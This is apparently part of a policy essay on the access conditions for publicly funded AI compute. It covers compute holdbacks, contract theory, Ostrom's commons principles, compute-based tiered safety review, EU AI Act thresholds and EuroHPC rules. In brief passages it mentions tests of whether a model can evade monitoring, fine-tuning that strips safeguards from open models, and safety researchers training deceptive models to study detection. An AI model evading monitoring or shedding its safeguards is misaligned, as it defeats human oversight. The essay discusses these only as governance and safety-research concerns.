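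A stronger solution is for the start-up to deposit a copy of its current weights with the operator before receiving its last 20,000 hours. It would also give permission to publish the final version, or the deposited one if no final version arrives. This follows an idea of the economist Oliver Hart. UNSW's *what is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016) explains that, because no contract can anticipate everything, it matters a great deal who has the right to decide when something unforeseen happens. A deposit gives that right to the funder. But the operator then has a valuable file to protect, and companies that already worry about their trade secrets will dislike the arrangement.

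### Vague duties and expensive ones

Some promises cannot be enforced by any of these means. Stigler mentions promises to be creative, noble or steadfast in a crisis, which people leave out of contracts or enforce only after a flagrant violation. A promise to "develop the model responsibly" is similar. The start-up and the funder could disagree in good faith about whether the start-up had kept it, and a judge would have no way to settle the matter. *Contributions of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström to Contract Theory* notes that, in general, a contract cannot directly enforce behaviour that nobody can describe and verify to a third party such as a court.

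The start-up could instead agree to a measurable duty, such as running two named safety tests and handing over the raw results, but this can draw effort away from goals that are not measured. UNSW explains the problem with the example of a teacher. If a school bases pay on test scores, the teacher spends less time on creativity, which the school also wants but cannot measure. Similarly, a start-up whose last compute hours depend on two tests will tune its model to those tests and may neglect risks they do not cover. It therefore makes sense to attach holdbacks to facts such as delivery, access and dates, and to let reviewers judge the quality of the work when the recipient next applies.

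A clear duty can also cost the recipient too much to fulfil. If releasing the weights would destroy a business worth $2 million, no penalty limited to the $274,000 allocation will persuade the start-up to release them. The funder would have to offer more computing time or ask for less.

Heavy conditions that nobody enforces are worse still, because they deter honest companies and leave the funder with recipients who never meant to comply. If complying with a duty costs $300,000, an honest company would lose $26,000 by accepting the allocation, so it stays away. A company that intends to default, and faces a 5 per cent chance of having to repay, expects to gain $260,300, so it applies.

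Screening applicants for wealth would solve the repayment problem but undermine the programme's purpose. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such requirements can improve decisions about risk but may also exclude people with few assets. In public compute, these are often the researchers and young companies the programme exists to help.

### Ostrom's principles on a rationed machine

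So far the funder has made all the rules. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems whose users governed themselves, some of them for centuries, and identified eight features that the lasting ones shared. The resource and its users have clear boundaries. Rules suit local conditions, and people take in proportion to what they contribute. Most users can take part in changing the rules. Monitors answer to the users or are users themselves. Penalties start small and grow. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise. In large systems, smaller bodies operate within larger ones.

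The evidence for these principles is good in the settings where she found them. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management* (2010) examined 91 studies and found the principles well supported. There is much less evidence for digital resources, where researchers have tested the principles only to a limited extent, according to *Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common* (2022). Applying them to computing time is an argument by analogy, and the analogy is stronger in some respects than in others.

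Boundaries are the easiest part, because an operator can close an account in seconds, whereas fishers struggle to keep strangers out of a bay. Monitoring is also possible while the jobs are on the machine, and users can do some of it themselves. In *Unveiling User Behavior on Summit Login Nodes as a User*, Wilkinson, Maheshwari and Ferreira da Silva sampled activity on a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for two years with only an ordinary user's access. They could see the job queues and running processes, and found evidence of misuse. Neither closing accounts nor monitoring jobs helps once the recipient has moved the model elsewhere.

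Graduated penalties suit public compute well. When a project's quarterly report is more than 30 days late, ALCF stops the project's members from submitting jobs, and after 90 days they lose their accounts. ALCF lifts the penalty within three business days of receiving the report, so a researcher who forgot can regain access quickly. Graduated penalties also address Stigler's worry about punishing small and large offences alike. Checking whether operators apply such rules consistently requires audit records.

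Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, rates graduated sanctions among the least developed parts of shared AI governance, with few penalties available short of exclusion. He calls his ratings a map and not a measurement, and judging by the ALCF rules, they seem to understate the sanctions some operators already have in writing. He is more persuasive on nested organisation, and gives EuroHPC, where national centres operate under a European body, as the clearest example.

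ALCF's process for resolving disputes only partly fits what Ostrom described. Users can appeal a suspension to the director, which is probably quick and cheap, but the director heads the organisation that imposed the suspension. A panel that included other users would be closer to Ostrom's description.

Public compute fits the commons model least well on the principle that users make the rules. Garrido-Merchán observes that administrators, rather than users, set eligibility and allocations for the American NAIRR, and he sees this as the main gap between public compute and a real commons. There is a good reason for part of that gap. Irrigators who vote for lax rules run short of water themselves, whereas recipients of public compute who voted to abolish the duty to publish would lose nothing, because the loss would fall on taxpayers, who would have no say in the vote.

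This suggests dividing the rules by whom a bad rule harms. Users suffer directly from poor queue limits, badly timed maintenance or an unfair split between large and small jobs, and they know more about these matters than the funder does, so a user board could reasonably have a binding vote on them. On publication, safety testing and audit, users should advise, particularly on how a duty would burden them, but someone who answers to the public should decide.

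Users also lack the security that Ostrom's communities had. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* includes long-term rights to the resource in its principle on the right to organise. A farmer who expects to draw from the same canal for 30 years has good reason to keep the neighbours' goodwill. ACCESS gives projects without a peer-reviewed grant 12 months at a time, extendable to five years. A research group that keeps coming back is in a similar position to the farmer, but a start-up that needs only one training run is not.

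### Professional norms

An obvious objection is that most researchers don't make these calculations. They publish because their careers depend on it and because they think they should, and they send in reports because a colleague at the computing centre asked for them. If so, the funder's inspection rate explains very little about whether they comply, and a system designed with cheats in mind would insult most of the people it deals with.

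The objection is largely right about academics and about duties their profession already values. Scientists want to publish papers, so the cost of that duty in the compliance condition is negative. Van der Meulen's stable outcomes also depend on factors besides penalties, including agreement on goals and a shared interest in peer review. Measured compliance rates in other publicly funded programmes are a better test of how far the objection holds than any model.

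But norms cover only some duties. Wilkinson and colleagues found users gaming the policies on Summit and using its shared login nodes as their only computing resource. This shows that people who care about good science can be careless about a shared machine, though it does not show that most users did this, and bending a queue rule is less serious than breaking a promise to release a model. There is also no established professional norm that a start-up should give away weights it could sell, and its investors may expect it to sell them.

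A holdback has another advantage over inspection when a funder cannot tell at the outset which kind of recipient it has. A scientist who was going to deliver the documentation anyway loses almost nothing under a holdback, provided the operator releases the remaining hours promptly on receiving it, whereas an inspection takes up the time of honest and dishonest recipients alike.

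## Safety review and audit scaled to the size of an allocation

A funder can use a holdback to make a start-up hand over its safety tests, but must first decide which projects need them. Under tiered review, the funder bases that decision largely on the size of the request.

### The American and British proposals

In *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, written for GovAI, Heim and Anderljung (2022) put this idea to the task force designing the American resource. They thought the task force had planned to protect sensitive data but had not done enough about the risks of the AI systems people would build.

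Under this scheme, an applicant for a small amount of compute describes the planned use and signs a code of conduct, and staff make spot checks. A large project follows the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, goes through an extended review and accepts policies on publication and use. It may also need an external audit or red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model do harm. Another option is to give a few dozen researchers early access and pay them for each flaw they find.

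They chose compute as the measure because models trained with more of it tend to perform better, and a more capable model has more uses, good and bad. The quality of the training data also matters, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Asking applicants what a model is for is not enough either, because the uses of a general model are hard to predict. The task force's final plan adopted only part of this.

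In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues criticised an official review of the country's computing needs for giving the risks of compute-intensive AI one short paragraph and no practical recommendations. They wanted to create tiers in Britain's AI Research Resource and to require AI companies to report training runs above a very high threshold, perhaps starting with a voluntary pilot. They also proposed "Know Your Customer" checks on anyone who uses very large amounts of compute for AI, similar to the checks banks make to prevent money laundering. A cloud company might check a customer against blacklists or investigate whether its chips could aid human rights abuses. They expected the checks to affect only a handful of customers.

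*Future of compute review*, evidence submitted by a group of AI governance experts, also outlines a tiered approach. The agreement between the two countries' proposals is weaker evidence than it seems, because Heim and Anderljung also signed the British response. It is more telling that another of its five signatories worked at OpenAI, which trains models large enough that they would fall under the reporting duty.

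A public programme needs customer checks less than a cloud company does, because applicants already give their names and describe their work. The checks could still show who owns a start-up, who will hold its accounts, and whether its founders lost an earlier allocation under another company name. They would not stop a reputable laboratory from building something dangerous by mistake.

### How a tier would work

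Heim and Anderljung leave the thresholds, reviewers and deadlines open. The table fills them in with hypothetical numbers.

| | Small request | Medium request | Large request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Under 10,000 GPU-hours | 10,000 to 700,000 GPU-hours | Over 700,000 GPU-hours |
| Questions | Purpose, any existing model used, any sensitive field | Also data sources, likely misuse, planned tests, release plans | Also security of the weights and a plan for outside testing |
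| Reviewer | Operator's staff | Two safety specialists, alongside the scientific panel | Independent panel |
| Time limit | Two weeks | Four weeks | Three months |
| Later checks | Random spot checks | Test results before the last fifth of the hours | Outside testing before release |

The start-up that wants 100,000 GPU-hours falls in the middle column. It writes a few pages on where its training text comes from, how someone could misuse the model, which tests it will run and whether it plans to release the weights. The two specialists can then approve the project, approve it with conditions, grant only part of the hours until they have seen early results, or refuse. For an ordinary language model, they would probably approve with conditions. For example, they might name two tests and require the start-up to hand over the raw results before it receives its last 20,000 hours.

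The agreement also has to cover what happens when reviewers miss their deadline. A small request could be approved automatically. Automatic approval makes less sense for a large one, so the operator's director could have to explain the delay in writing and set a new date.

Heim and Anderljung suggest another outcome for models that are useful to other researchers but risky to release. The programme would host the model and let people use it through an API, which returns the model's answers without giving out a copy. The operator could filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. This would preserve some control after the computing time runs out, which few access conditions do. This arrangement suits a university group that wants to share its work safely. A start-up would presumably keep its own copy of the weights, and the operator's filters would not apply to that copy.

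### From GPU-hours to operations

Laws on AI models usually count operations, meaning single additions or multiplications, instead of hours. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ of them a second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) in a number format common in AI training, according to the forum post *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*. Training runs fall well short of that speed because chips wait for data and for one another. At 40 per cent of the maximum, the start-up's allocation gives

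100,000 GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second ≈ 1.4 × 10²³ operations.

The same conversion, at the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour, puts the main thresholds in terms a funder can use.

| Operations | H100 GPU-hours | Market value | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 69,000 | $190,000 | European Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model |
| 1.4 × 10²³ | 100,000 | $274,000 | The start-up's whole allocation |
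| 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | $19 million | EU law presumes the most advanced capabilities |

The start-up is therefore just above the lower threshold and at about one-seventieth of the upper one. Its position above the lower threshold is uncertain, because if its software kept the chips at only 25 per cent of their maximum speed, the same 100,000 hours would yield 9 × 10²² operations, which is below 10²³. Two companies with identical allocations could fall on different sides of the threshold if one has better engineers who make its software more efficient.

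Almost no recipient could reach the upper threshold, because doing so would take the whole capacity of the American resource, about 5,000 H100s, for 58 days.

### What the EU's AI Act already requires

The AI Act regulates providers, the organisations that develop a model, or have one developed, and place it on the EU market under their own name. It applies regardless of where the computing power comes from. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that it also covers providers outside the Union. An American company that trains a model on public compute at home and sells it in Europe has the same duties as a European one.

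The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone duties on high-risk systems, but left the upper threshold unchanged. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the text in force from 27 July 2026, which still presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The lower threshold has a weaker legal basis, since the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as an indicative test in guidelines that do not bind the courts. Under this test, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The law may still exclude a narrow model above this threshold or cover a versatile one below it.

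If the start-up sells access to its language model in Europe, it will probably have four duties under the EU AI Act. It must keep technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can request, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content. The documentation has to cover the model's architecture, its training and test data, and the computing power and energy used to train it. A funder can save itself and the start-up work by accepting a copy of this documentation in place of its own form. It would need a confidentiality agreement, because the Act's confidentiality rules protect what regulators obtain under the Act, not a copy given to a supercomputing centre.

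Releasing the model as open source removes the first two duties, and a provider outside the EU no longer needs a representative there. The copyright policy and the public summary remain compulsory. To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and use a licence that lets anyone use, change and distribute the model. The European Commission adds that the provider may not charge for it. This exemption gives a start-up a small extra reason to make a commons contribution, but the saved paperwork is worth far less than a model that customers would pay for.

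The research exemptions go further. Article 2(6) of the Act excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) excludes research and development before a model reaches the market. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the July amendments, changes other parts of Article 2 but not these two paragraphs. A physics group that trains a model for its own experiments therefore has no duties to the regulator. A group that publishes its weights for anyone to download is less clearly exempt, because the Commission counts downloads as one way of placing a model on the market.

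Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, rarely triggers these duties. The Commission treats someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the start-up fine-tuned an open model whose training took 10²⁴ operations, it would have to use about 231,000 GPU-hours to cross that threshold, more than twice its allocation. Anyone who crossed it would have to document only the changes and the new data. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 2.3 million GPU-hours, for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for those whose capabilities could do harm across the EU.

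Providers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will reach it. They must also test the model against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties do not apply to a model trained with 1.4 × 10²³ operations unless the Commission designates it individually. The general-purpose rules would give a funder documents about the start-up's model but no safety tests, so a funder that wants tests has to require them in the user agreement.

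The Act's penalties, on the other hand, do not depend on unused computing time. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A start-up with $30,000 in the bank cannot pay a large fine, but it may fear losing its European customers. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the duties have applied since August 2025. Models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply.

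### What an operator can see

An operator knows who holds each account, when every job started and stopped, how many processors it used and how much storage the project fills. It can usually also see the names of the programs and measure how much power they draw.

The operator can also use the logs to calculate the most computation that could have gone into training the model. At the chips' full rated speed, 100,000 GPU-hours yield at most 3.6 × 10²³ operations, or about twice that with less precise 8-bit arithmetic. The operator can therefore be sure, without looking at any of the start-up's files, that nobody reached 10²⁵ operations with this allocation alone.

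The purpose of the work is much harder to see. A model that summarises medical notes and one that writes fraudulent emails can leave nearly identical logs, with the same software running on the same chips for the same number of days. Administrators can technically open most unencrypted files, although contracts and data protection law limit when they may do so. Opening them often doesn't help much because, for example, a folder containing billions of words does not show whether the company had permission to use them.

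The public machine holds no record of later training done elsewhere. After the start-up has copied its weights, it can train the model for another 1,000 GPU-hours on a commercial cloud for $2,740 and teach it something the reviewers would not have approved.

A financial audit can confirm that a start-up received the compute hours it charged to a voucher, but not how it used them.

An audit of use can show more. The start-up said it would run 256 chips for 16 days. If the logs show that eight chips ran day and night for more than a year, with traffic that peaked in office hours, the start-up was probably serving customers. This is good evidence of a breach, but the auditor should still ask for an explanation, because a long series of small experiments can also keep a few chips busy. Resale is easier to prove if the accounts belong to people who do not work for the start-up.

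Auditing the model itself can show how it behaved in particular tests on a particular day. Testers may establish that it gives dangerous chemical instructions, but if they get none, someone with more time or better questions still might. The tests also reveal little about the training data, apart from passages the model repeats word for word.

An auditor also has to know that the start-up has supplied the right model. Before the start-up copies its weights, the operator can record a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. If the hash later matches, the auditor has the model from the public machine, but a mismatch proves only that somebody altered the file, perhaps just to make it smaller. The check takes almost no effort and does not require the operator to keep the weights, so companies should find it easier to accept than a deposit.

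### Is compute a good trigger?

Fine-tuning is the biggest problem for tiers based on allocation size in a public programme. Heim and Anderljung say that adapting an existing model is typically far cheaper than training one from scratch. They put Google's PaLM, a leading language model of 2022, at $9 million to $23 million in training compute, whereas a study of anti-Muslim bias in OpenAI's GPT-3 probably needed less than $100. A user with a few hundred GPU-hours could remove the safeguards from a powerful open model, and under the hypothetical scheme above, the request would need only a short form.

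The programme could ask every applicant which model they are starting from and whether they intend to change its safeguards. Staff can then pick out the few requests that deserve attention, provided that applicants answer honestly. This is more practical than adding the original model's compute to the new hours. That method would put 100 hours of work on a model trained with 10²⁵ operations in the top tier, but it would also put a linguistics student's harmless project on the same model there.

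Applicants can also avoid a threshold by splitting the work. If full review started at 70,000 GPU-hours, the start-up could request 50,000 hours from each of two centres and move the half-trained model from one to the other. Each centre would see 7.2 × 10²² operations, half the total used to train the model. The AI Act deals with this in principle by counting the cumulative compute behind a model. A funder can do the same by requiring applicants to declare all the hours they use for a model, wherever they get them, and by letting centres compare the names of projects and lead researchers. Hours from a commercial cloud would still go unnoticed unless the start-up declared them or an auditor asked for its invoices.

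Compute has also become a worse guide to capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year used under 10²⁶ operations. Many used far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the piece. A rule that started at 10²⁶ would have exempted most of the models that this leading developer released that year. OpenAI's GPT-5 set a new standard when it came out, but it took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains. The gains came from scaling up post-training, the later stage in which developers improve a model already trained on large amounts of text. Epoch AI expected compute to rise again with later models.

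France and Germany objected to the threshold for a different reason. They wanted a higher one to spare their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April 2026, tens of models were about to pass 10²⁵ operations and the Commission had not committed to an update. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) nevertheless lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. A fixed threshold can easily cover many unremarkable models and miss a few very capable ones.

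These objections count more against using compute to decide which models are dangerous than against using it to decide which applications to read carefully. The operator knows the number of hours before training starts and meters them itself, so the applicant cannot lie about them. Capability cannot be tested that early. The funder would still need to revise its thresholds every year and review some smaller requests at random, because otherwise applicants will learn to request slightly less than the threshold, such as 9,900 hours.

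### Capability and field of use

Once a model exists, capability tests are a better trigger for review than compute. The AI Act already lets the Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ operations if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, and a provider above that threshold can argue that its model falls short of them. In a public programme, compute could determine which projects have to run tests, and the results could determine whether further review is needed. If the start-up's model gave no useful help with weapons or hacking, the operator would release the last 20,000 hours. Otherwise, outside testers would examine the model first.

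Choosing the measure is difficult. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Scores vary with the data and with how each developer divides text into units. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the proposal but points out that perplexity ignores everything a model learns in post-training. Kaplan's figures, as IT之家 reports them, show how much this omission matters. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, the quantity behind perplexity, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the later o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have restricted the weaker model first.

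Kaplan prefers to combine several checks, including capability benchmarks, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and audits by outsiders who work inside the company. Such audits make sense at a leading laboratory, but for a start-up with $274,000 of public compute, a funder could justify little more than two or three tests for specific dangers.

Field of use is a simpler trigger for stricter review than compute, and it covers cases that a compute threshold misses. Heim and Anderljung suggest stricter requirements in areas such as health care and biometric identification. They also note that someone could use a drug discovery tool to design toxic substances, and that leading protein folding models need much less compute than leading language models. A single compute threshold would therefore be too high for biology or too low for language. A programme could set separate thresholds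 for different fields, or move any request in a listed field up one tier. Both options depend on applicants describing their field correctly, but the scientists who review the proposal should notice if a project described as "sequence modelling" is about viruses.

### Cost, privacy and academic freedom

The cost of a review depends only loosely on the size of the project. If reviewing the start-up's request takes seven days of expert time at $600 a day, the review costs $4,200, or 1.5 per cent of the allocation's value. The same review of a 1,000-hour request would cost more than the computing time. A red team that charged $50,000 would add 18 per cent to the cost of the start-up's project but only about 0.3 per cent to that of a model trained with 10²⁵ operations. These differences are a reason to use tiers, and perhaps to reserve outside testers for the top tier or for models that have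 done badly in cheaper tests.

Privacy is a more serious objection to audits than to review. An auditor who opens a hospital's files may see patients' records, and other users' files can contain unpublished results. The operator can avoid most of this exposure by starting with logs and invoices, which are usually enough to answer questions about money and resale. It should open files only for a specific reason and with the recipient present, and auditors should examine them on the public machine without taking copies.

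Monitoring how people use a hosted model creates similar difficulties. Heim and Anderljung want operators to look for suspicious activity, such as the generation of large amounts of political content, but a political scientist who studies propaganda would also generate large amounts of it.

Review triggers based on field or capability would fall heavily on people who study dangerous behaviour in order to prevent it. A safety researcher may train a model to deceive in order to learn how to detect deception, and a security researcher may need a model that finds software flaws. The experts behind the British evidence wanted more public compute for this kind of work. If nervous reviewers find it easiest to refuse, tiered review could take compute away from the people best able to make AI safer.

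A published list of grounds for refusal, such as a credible risk of helping someone make a biological weapon, leaves reviewers much less room to act on personal or political dislike than a test of "responsible AI practices" does. Applicants should get written reasons for a refusal and be able to appeal to people who do not work for the operator. Before refusing a project, reviewers should have to consider whether it could go ahead under tighter conditions, for example on processors with no internet connection and with the model weights deleted at the end.

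## The rules as written: the European Union

Most of the safety tiers described above exist only as proposals, and people who use EuroHPC's machines today work under simpler rules. EuroHPC JU, the joint undertaking that runs the programme, tells prospective users of its AI Factories that they generally commit to acknowledging the resources in related publications, contributing to dissemination events, and submitting a report after the allocation ends. These commitments do not require a start-up to release or test its model.

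These commitments summarise several layers of rules. A Council regulation sets out who may use the machines, for what purposes and when users must pay. EuroHPC's Governing Board, on which the European Commission and the participating states sit, turns the regulation into an Access Policy. Terms of Reference add conditions for particular calls, and each call's "full call details" bring together what an applicant needs to know.

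EuroHPC's rules cover only the EU's share of each machine, which the 2021 regulation caps at 50 per cent for the largest supercomputers and 35 per cent for mid-range ones. The countries that paid for the rest allocate the remaining time themselves. The start-up might therefore get time on the same machine through a national programme with different duties.

EuroHPC's written duties show what it intends to ask for, but not whether anyone complies. EuroHPC had awarded time to 2,334 projects by autumn 2025, according to *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (Wood, 2025). A count of how many finished projects had submitted their reports would be better evidence of compliance.

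### What the regulation asks of users

Regulation 2021/1173, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)569* reproduces in its original form, places few duties directly on users. The main one is to "adopt an open science approach to disseminating knowledge gained through access" to the machines, but small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) doing private innovation are exempt. The NAIRR Task Force proposed a similar exemption for small American businesses.

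"Knowledge gained" clearly covers a scientific finding, but much less clearly covers a model's weights, which are more a product of the work than knowledge about it. The regulation leaves further definition of the open science rules to the Governing Board, which could settle the question without new legislation.

Under the regulation, the machines should be used primarily for publicly funded research and innovation, public sector applications, and private innovation by smaller companies. Companies pay market prices for commercial use, which may take up no more than 20 per cent of the EU's time on each machine. Read literally, the open science duty applies even to a large manufacturer that pays full price, because the only exemption is for SMEs. That would defeat the usual purpose of paying for proprietary use, but the regulation allows "specific conditions" for commercial users, which presumably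 solve the problem.

In 2021 the same article required use of the machines to "focus on civilian applications". The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025) would have widened this to civilian and security applications. The final text, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), replaced the paragraph with one that mentions neither. The 2021 regulation already let the EU demand direct access in cases essential to its security and defence, so military work was never wholly excluded. For ordinary users, a ban on military use now has to come from the conditions of the call.

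Ethics has a less certain place in the rules. When the EU amended the regulation in 2024 to create the AI Factories, the European Parliament wanted to limit eligibility to proposals for "trustworthy and ethical" AI, with help from the ethics appraisal system of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Parliament had only an advisory role in this law. The Council's announcement of the adopted text, republished by IEU Monitoring (2024), instead highlights special access conditions for start-ups and SMEs.

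EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) supports scientific uses of AI "with a focus on ethical Artificial Intelligence". Reviewers assess proposals for excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. They could mark down a harmful project under one of these headings, but they do not score ethics separately, and the call page has no test for whether a project is ethical.

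### Four ways into an AI Factory

EuroHPC offers three access modes for companies and a separate one for science. The table follows EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025), a presentation for applicants, and the current call pages.

| Access mode | Intended users | How EuroHPC selects them |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | Companies new to supercomputing that need little time | First come, first served |
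| Fast Lane | Companies that know supercomputing and need a medium amount | First come, first served |
| Large Scale | Companies that need a large amount | Panel of experts, after fixed cut-off dates |
| AI for Science | Researchers, public bodies, and companies in EU-funded research projects | Technical check and peer review, about one month |

The industrial modes together may use up to 30 per cent of EuroHPC's share of computing time, and the scientific mode up to 25 per cent. Computing time is free in all four modes. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) promises access within two working days and "without extensive procedures", much like what the Polish start-ups that Interface interviewed had hoped for.

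The start-up that wants 100,000 GPU-hours would probably need Large Scale access and a review by the expert panel. This is a form of tiered review, but the panel judges whether a project deserves the time and can use it well. The start-up might avoid the panel by making several smaller Fast Lane requests, unless EuroHPC adds them together.

Some applicants skip evaluation even for large requests. Winners of the EIC Accelerator, an EU competition for innovative companies, pass without further evaluation by EuroHPC and get priority. EU-funded research projects get the same treatment in the scientific mode. This saves good applicants from being reviewed twice. It also means that a project that wasn't asked about misuse when it won EU funding is unlikely to be asked when it applies for computing time.

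Scrutiny thus increases with the size of an industrial request, but the three general commitments do not. EuroHPC lists them for all AI Factory users and adds that further conditions depend on the call. The scientific call may ask for somewhat more reporting. Granted AI, a website that lists grants, includes templates for a progress report and a final report among its documents. ACCESS in the United States uses a progress report to decide whether to release the second half of an allocation, but a template alone doesn't show that EuroHPC does anything similar.

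The documents also differ on how long a scientific allocation lasts. The call page gives six months, whereas slides from June 2026 list twelve for collaborative AI projects (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Recipients need to know which applies because the final report is due when the allocation ends.

### An industrial call in detail

A 2024 call for AI and data-intensive projects shows the conditions most clearly in its full details. EuroHPC JU (2024) opened it to companies of all sizes and to public bodies, before the three industrial modes existed. The largest of its fixed allocations was 50,000 node-hours on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy. A node is a unit of the machine that holds several processors. Wood's figures imply an average of just under four GPUs per node across EuroHPC's machines, so the allocation came to roughly 190,000 GPU-hours. That is nearly twice what the start-up wants, though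 on older chips.

Two independent experts scored each proposal from 0 to 5 on three criteria. A proposal needed at least 3 on each and 10 in total. EuroHPC then gave out the hours in the order the proposals arrived until none were left.

The lead researcher on a successful application had to submit a final report within three months, using EuroHPC's template, with the results of the work and comments on the machines. The call also required the researcher's employment contract to last at least three months beyond the allocation. The two periods match, presumably so that someone is still there to write the report. Other funders could easily copy this precaution.

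Applicants also agreed to let EuroHPC publish the report, with the team's names and affiliations, a year after the allocation ended. They had to help prepare publicity material if EuroHPC asked. Any paper that described the results had to include a set acknowledgement with the project's number and the name of the machine. Anyone can search for that number to find out what a project has published, without the recipient's cooperation.

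Finally, the applicant "commits to not use the project results for military purposes". The duty has no end date, so it still applies after the compute hours run out. But it binds only the applicant, so if the start-up released its model weights and an army downloaded them, the start-up would not itself have used them for a military purpose. The call details don't describe how compliance would be checked.

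The table sorts the duties in the regulation, as amended in 2026, and in this call.

| Kind of duty | What the text requires | Who owes it | Stated cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Final report within three months | Every project in the 2024 call | Possible bar on future applications |
| Publication | "Open science approach" to knowledge gained | All users except SMEs doing private innovation | None |
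| Acknowledgement | Set wording in papers | Any project in the 2024 call that publishes its results | None |
| Ethics | Not a duty, but some calls favour "ethical" AI | Nobody | None |
| Permitted purpose | No military use of results | Every project in the 2024 call | None |
| Audit | Certified audit of running costs and users' hours | The operator | None |
| Release of results | Open frontier models "made widely available" | Winners of a special competition | None |

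An SME working on its own product does not have to write a paper or share data, code or weights, but under the 2024 conditions it must write a report that EuroHPC may publish. A company that expects publication will probably leave out anything a competitor could use. Larger companies get free computing time for EU-funded research and must practise open science in return, but the regulation does not require them to release a model.

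The penalty for a missing report can deter start-ups even if EuroHPC rarely applies it. EuroHPC may disqualify future proposals from "any member of the research group", so a start-up could not easily avoid the penalty by registering a new company. Suppose the report takes four days to write and costs $2,000 in staff time. If exclusion costs the start-up $82,200 on average, as in the earlier example, writing the report is cheaper as long as EuroHPC penalises at least about one missing report in 40.

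However, the bar is optional, because a missing report "may" disqualify later proposals. It also applies only to the report, the easiest duty to fulfil. The call details list no consequence for breaking the far more important promise about military use.

### Whether audit powers reach free computing time

The *Annotated Grant Agreement* (2025), a guide to the EU's standard grant contract, covers audits, the rejection of costs, grant reductions and administrative sanctions. Several of these powers take away money that a recipient has claimed. A start-up with free computing time claims no costs and receives no payments from EuroHPC, so EuroHPC has nothing to reject or reduce.

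EuroHPC's regulation does not settle the matter explicitly, and the answer seems to differ between its two main provisions. Article 27 provides for audits of "expenditure on actions" or activities that EU programmes fund. These audits probably do not cover the start-up, because EuroHPC and the host country paid for its hours and the start-up received only access to a machine. A university that uses the same machine in a Horizon Europe project can expect auditors to examine its spending on salaries and travel, but only because it also has a grant.

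Fraud investigations probably do cover free computing time. Article 28 allows OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, and EPPO, its public prosecutor, to investigate fraud that affects the EU's financial interests "in connection with an agreement, a decision or a contract funded under this Regulation". EU money pays for the hours, so a large company that posed as an SME to avoid the fee, or a start-up that secretly sold its hours, would seem to be covered. But most of the duties in the table are things like filing a report or publishing as promised, and a recipient that neglects them has not committed fraud.

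Article 28 also requires agreements, decisions and contracts that implement the regulation to expressly allow checks by the Commission, EuroHPC, the Court of Auditors and the two anti-fraud bodies. Such a provision would remove some of the doubt. The 2024 call details contain none, but they only complement the Access Policy and the Terms of Reference, either of which could include one. Successful applicants accept their award on an online platform before the operator contacts them. A sentence in that acceptance giving auditors access to the project's files and invoices would settle the point.

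The strictest audit duty in the regulation falls on the operator, whereas the toughest rules in the American design fell on suppliers. The centre that hosts a machine must have a certified audit procedure that covers its running costs and "the access times of the users". By 31 January each year, it must send the Governing Board an audit report and data on how the previous year's time was used. The audit should catch an operator that gives the EU fewer hours than it paid for. It can't confirm that a recipient trained the model it described, because logs are a poor guide to what the computing time was for.

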